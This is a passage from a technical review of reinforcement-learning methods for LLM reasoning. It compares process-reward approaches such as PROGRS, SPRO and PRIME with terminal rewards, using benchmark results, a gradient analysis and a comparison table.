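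Amplifying the changes so far can still speed up training if they are mostly good. With the same starting model and training data as PRIME, SPRO averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks after 400 updates, compared with 36.0% for PRIME and 33.5% for GRPO. It reached the same accuracy as GRPO in 29% of the GPU hours, partly because its responses were about a third shorter. Its outputs also became more varied at first, which is consistent with a reward for moving away from an unusually predictable starting model.

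In the same experiment, PRIME outperformed GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks but scored about two points lower on both programming benchmarks.

### Process scores centred on the outcome

A process reward model often gives high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has to maximize an expression in four variables. The language model assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The process reward model still gives this orderly but wrong argument a score of 0.736.

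Their method, PROGRS, averages the step scores into one score per response and deducts from it where neighbouring scores fluctuate. For wrong answers, it then subtracts the average score of the wrong answers in the group, here 0.643, which leaves this response with a bonus of 0.093. Correct answers keep their full score. PROGRS multiplies the result by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the GRPO advantage. Every token in a response gets the same value, so there is no reward-to-go over steps.

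Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe the subtraction as a baseline that leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is incorrect, because whether training applies the subtraction depends on the answer. If $z$ is the score of the whole response, in the sense of a gradient, and $P$ the probability of a correct answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{wrong}\}\big] = \nabla_\theta(1-P) = -\nabla_\theta P.$$

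Subtracting a constant $c$ from wrong responses therefore adds $\lambda c\,\nabla_\theta P$ to the expected gradient, the same as an extra terminal reward of $\lambda c$ for correct answers. Wrong answers had an average process score of about 0.56, so the addition is considerable. This also explains why centring works, since it makes a correct answer count for more than a fluent argument.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500 with eight responses per prompt and 74.1% with four. Training with terminal rewards reached 68.4% with eight responses and 69.7% with sixteen, so PROGRS was more accurate with fewer responses. Without centring, PROGRS scored only 67.8%.

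Results were less consistent elsewhere. On the 2025 AIME, terminal rewards with eight responses did slightly better. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS did better than the stronger of two terminal-reward runs on three benchmarks, including MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%), but scored lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%).

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also applied the scores step by step, without the deduction for fluctuating scores. With four responses per prompt, this reached 65.7% on MATH-500, which is 8.4 points below the whole-response version and also lower than the terminal reward with eight responses. The scores seem to help by ranking complete responses more finely, as in the analysis of PRIME.

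### Mixed results from other comparisons

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), process rewards alone raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 33.1% to 63.7%, while terminal rewards alone raised it to 53.8%. The difference can't be due to successes being rare, because at a 33% success rate plain REINFORCE needs only about two attempts to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

The results for the mixtures are also puzzling. Accuracy was 61.1% with nine-tenths process reward and 57.4% with half, but 49.3% with one-tenth, which is 4.5 points lower than with none. Sampling error on the 1,319 test questions is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but two training runs with identical settings could differ by that much.

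*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained a model on synthetic logic problems and varied the weight of a process reward, given for matching a reference derivation. With a terminal reward alone, the model got worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. Giving the process reward a weight of 20% prevented this. The reward is "outcome-gated", which implies that a matching derivation gets no reward unless the answer is also correct. If so, the process reward can't make rewards more frequent, and can only favour correct answers reached by sound reasoning over those reached by luck.

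Other gains are small. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds checkable process supervision to GRPO. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 43.6% with one base model and from 51.2% to 52.3% with another, and responses became 11% and 14% shorter, respectively. S-GRPO, another process-supervised method also tested, scored below plain GRPO with both models, at 39.1% and 49.6%.

For agents that analyse data, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that process rewards led to higher accuracy than terminal rewards, reaching 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another. With terminal rewards, the model's choices became much more uniform and its reward stopped rising after 200 updates, whereas with process rewards its choices stayed more varied and its reward kept rising. This suggests that process rewards help keep a model trying different approaches, a benefit missing from the noise analysis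 because a less noisy gradient estimate doesn't provide it by itself.

Process rewards alone can also make training collapse. *PRPO* (2026) attributes this to fluctuating step scores that push the policy in conflicting directions. It proposes shifting the process rewards to agree with the outcome instead of taking their minimum as Cheng and colleagues do, because the minimum discards most of the scores.

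### Rarity or extra information

The table lists the comparisons in order of success rate before training. The last column gives the improvement from the per-step method divided by the improvement from the terminal reward. All other figures are percentages.

| Comparison | Before | Terminal | Per-step | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, small model | 33.1 | 53.8 | 63.7 | 1.5 |
| PRIME, 240 updates | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
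| SPRO, 400 updates | 22.8 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 1.5 |
| GRPO-VPS, stronger model | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 1.0 |
| GRPO-VPS, weaker model | 15.9 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
| Points on the broader mathematics set, training problems | 15.6 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 2.2 |
| GSM-Infinite, 8 operations | 13.4 | 68.4 | 65.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM-Infinite, 16 operations | 5.6 | 8.4 | 41.5 | 13 |
| GSM-Infinite, 24 operations | 5.6 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 3.9 |
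| Nearly unsolvable problems | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | no terminal gain |

In the rows with a starting success rate above 10%, per-step methods improved the model at most 2.2 times as much as the terminal reward did. All the larger ratios occur at starting rates below 6%. This matches the prediction, but the last three rows come from a single method that also had reference solutions, so it is hard to separate the effect of rare success from the effect of the extra information.

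Fu and colleagues ran comparisons that help separate the effect of the reference solution from that of the judge model. One method rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable, and another trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that can see the solution. At 16 operations these reached 12.6% and 10.2%, compared with 41.5% for points, so having the reference solution is not enough. Rewards for correctness used the same judge model and reached only 7.5%, so having the judge is not enough either. The gain came from using the judge to measure progress along the reference solution.

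That progress measure still depends on knowledge from stronger models. Gemini models wrote the reference solutions to the competition problems and extracted the points from those solutions. PROGRS used a 7-billion-parameter scorer to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. A process reward can therefore work partly as distillation, transferring knowledge about the problem from a larger model to the policy. The comparisons don't show how much of the gain would remain if the grader were no stronger than the policy.

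Some comparisons also leave out the computation used for grading. The limit of 400 million tokens for GSM-Infinite doesn't include the judge, which reads each attempt four times, from the beginning each time. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also leave out their scorer's computation, which they acknowledge can add substantially to the total for training. A terminal-reward run could use that computation for more attempts. The timings for PRIME and SPRO do include the time taken to produce their rewards, and both methods still reached a given level of performance sooner than their terminal-reward baselines. However, neither was tested where successes were rare.
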